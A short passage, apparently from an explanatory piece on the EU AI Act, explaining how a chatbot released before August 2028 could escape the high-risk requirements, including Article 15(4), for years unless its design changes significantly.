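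Products already on the market get a further exemption. If the maker releases Ana's chatbot before August 2028, the high-risk requirements will apply only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change, but adding notes probably would not, even if it counts as learning, because the write rule would still be working as designed. A private clinic's patients could therefore use the chatbot for years, as their histories grew, before Article 15(4) applied to it.
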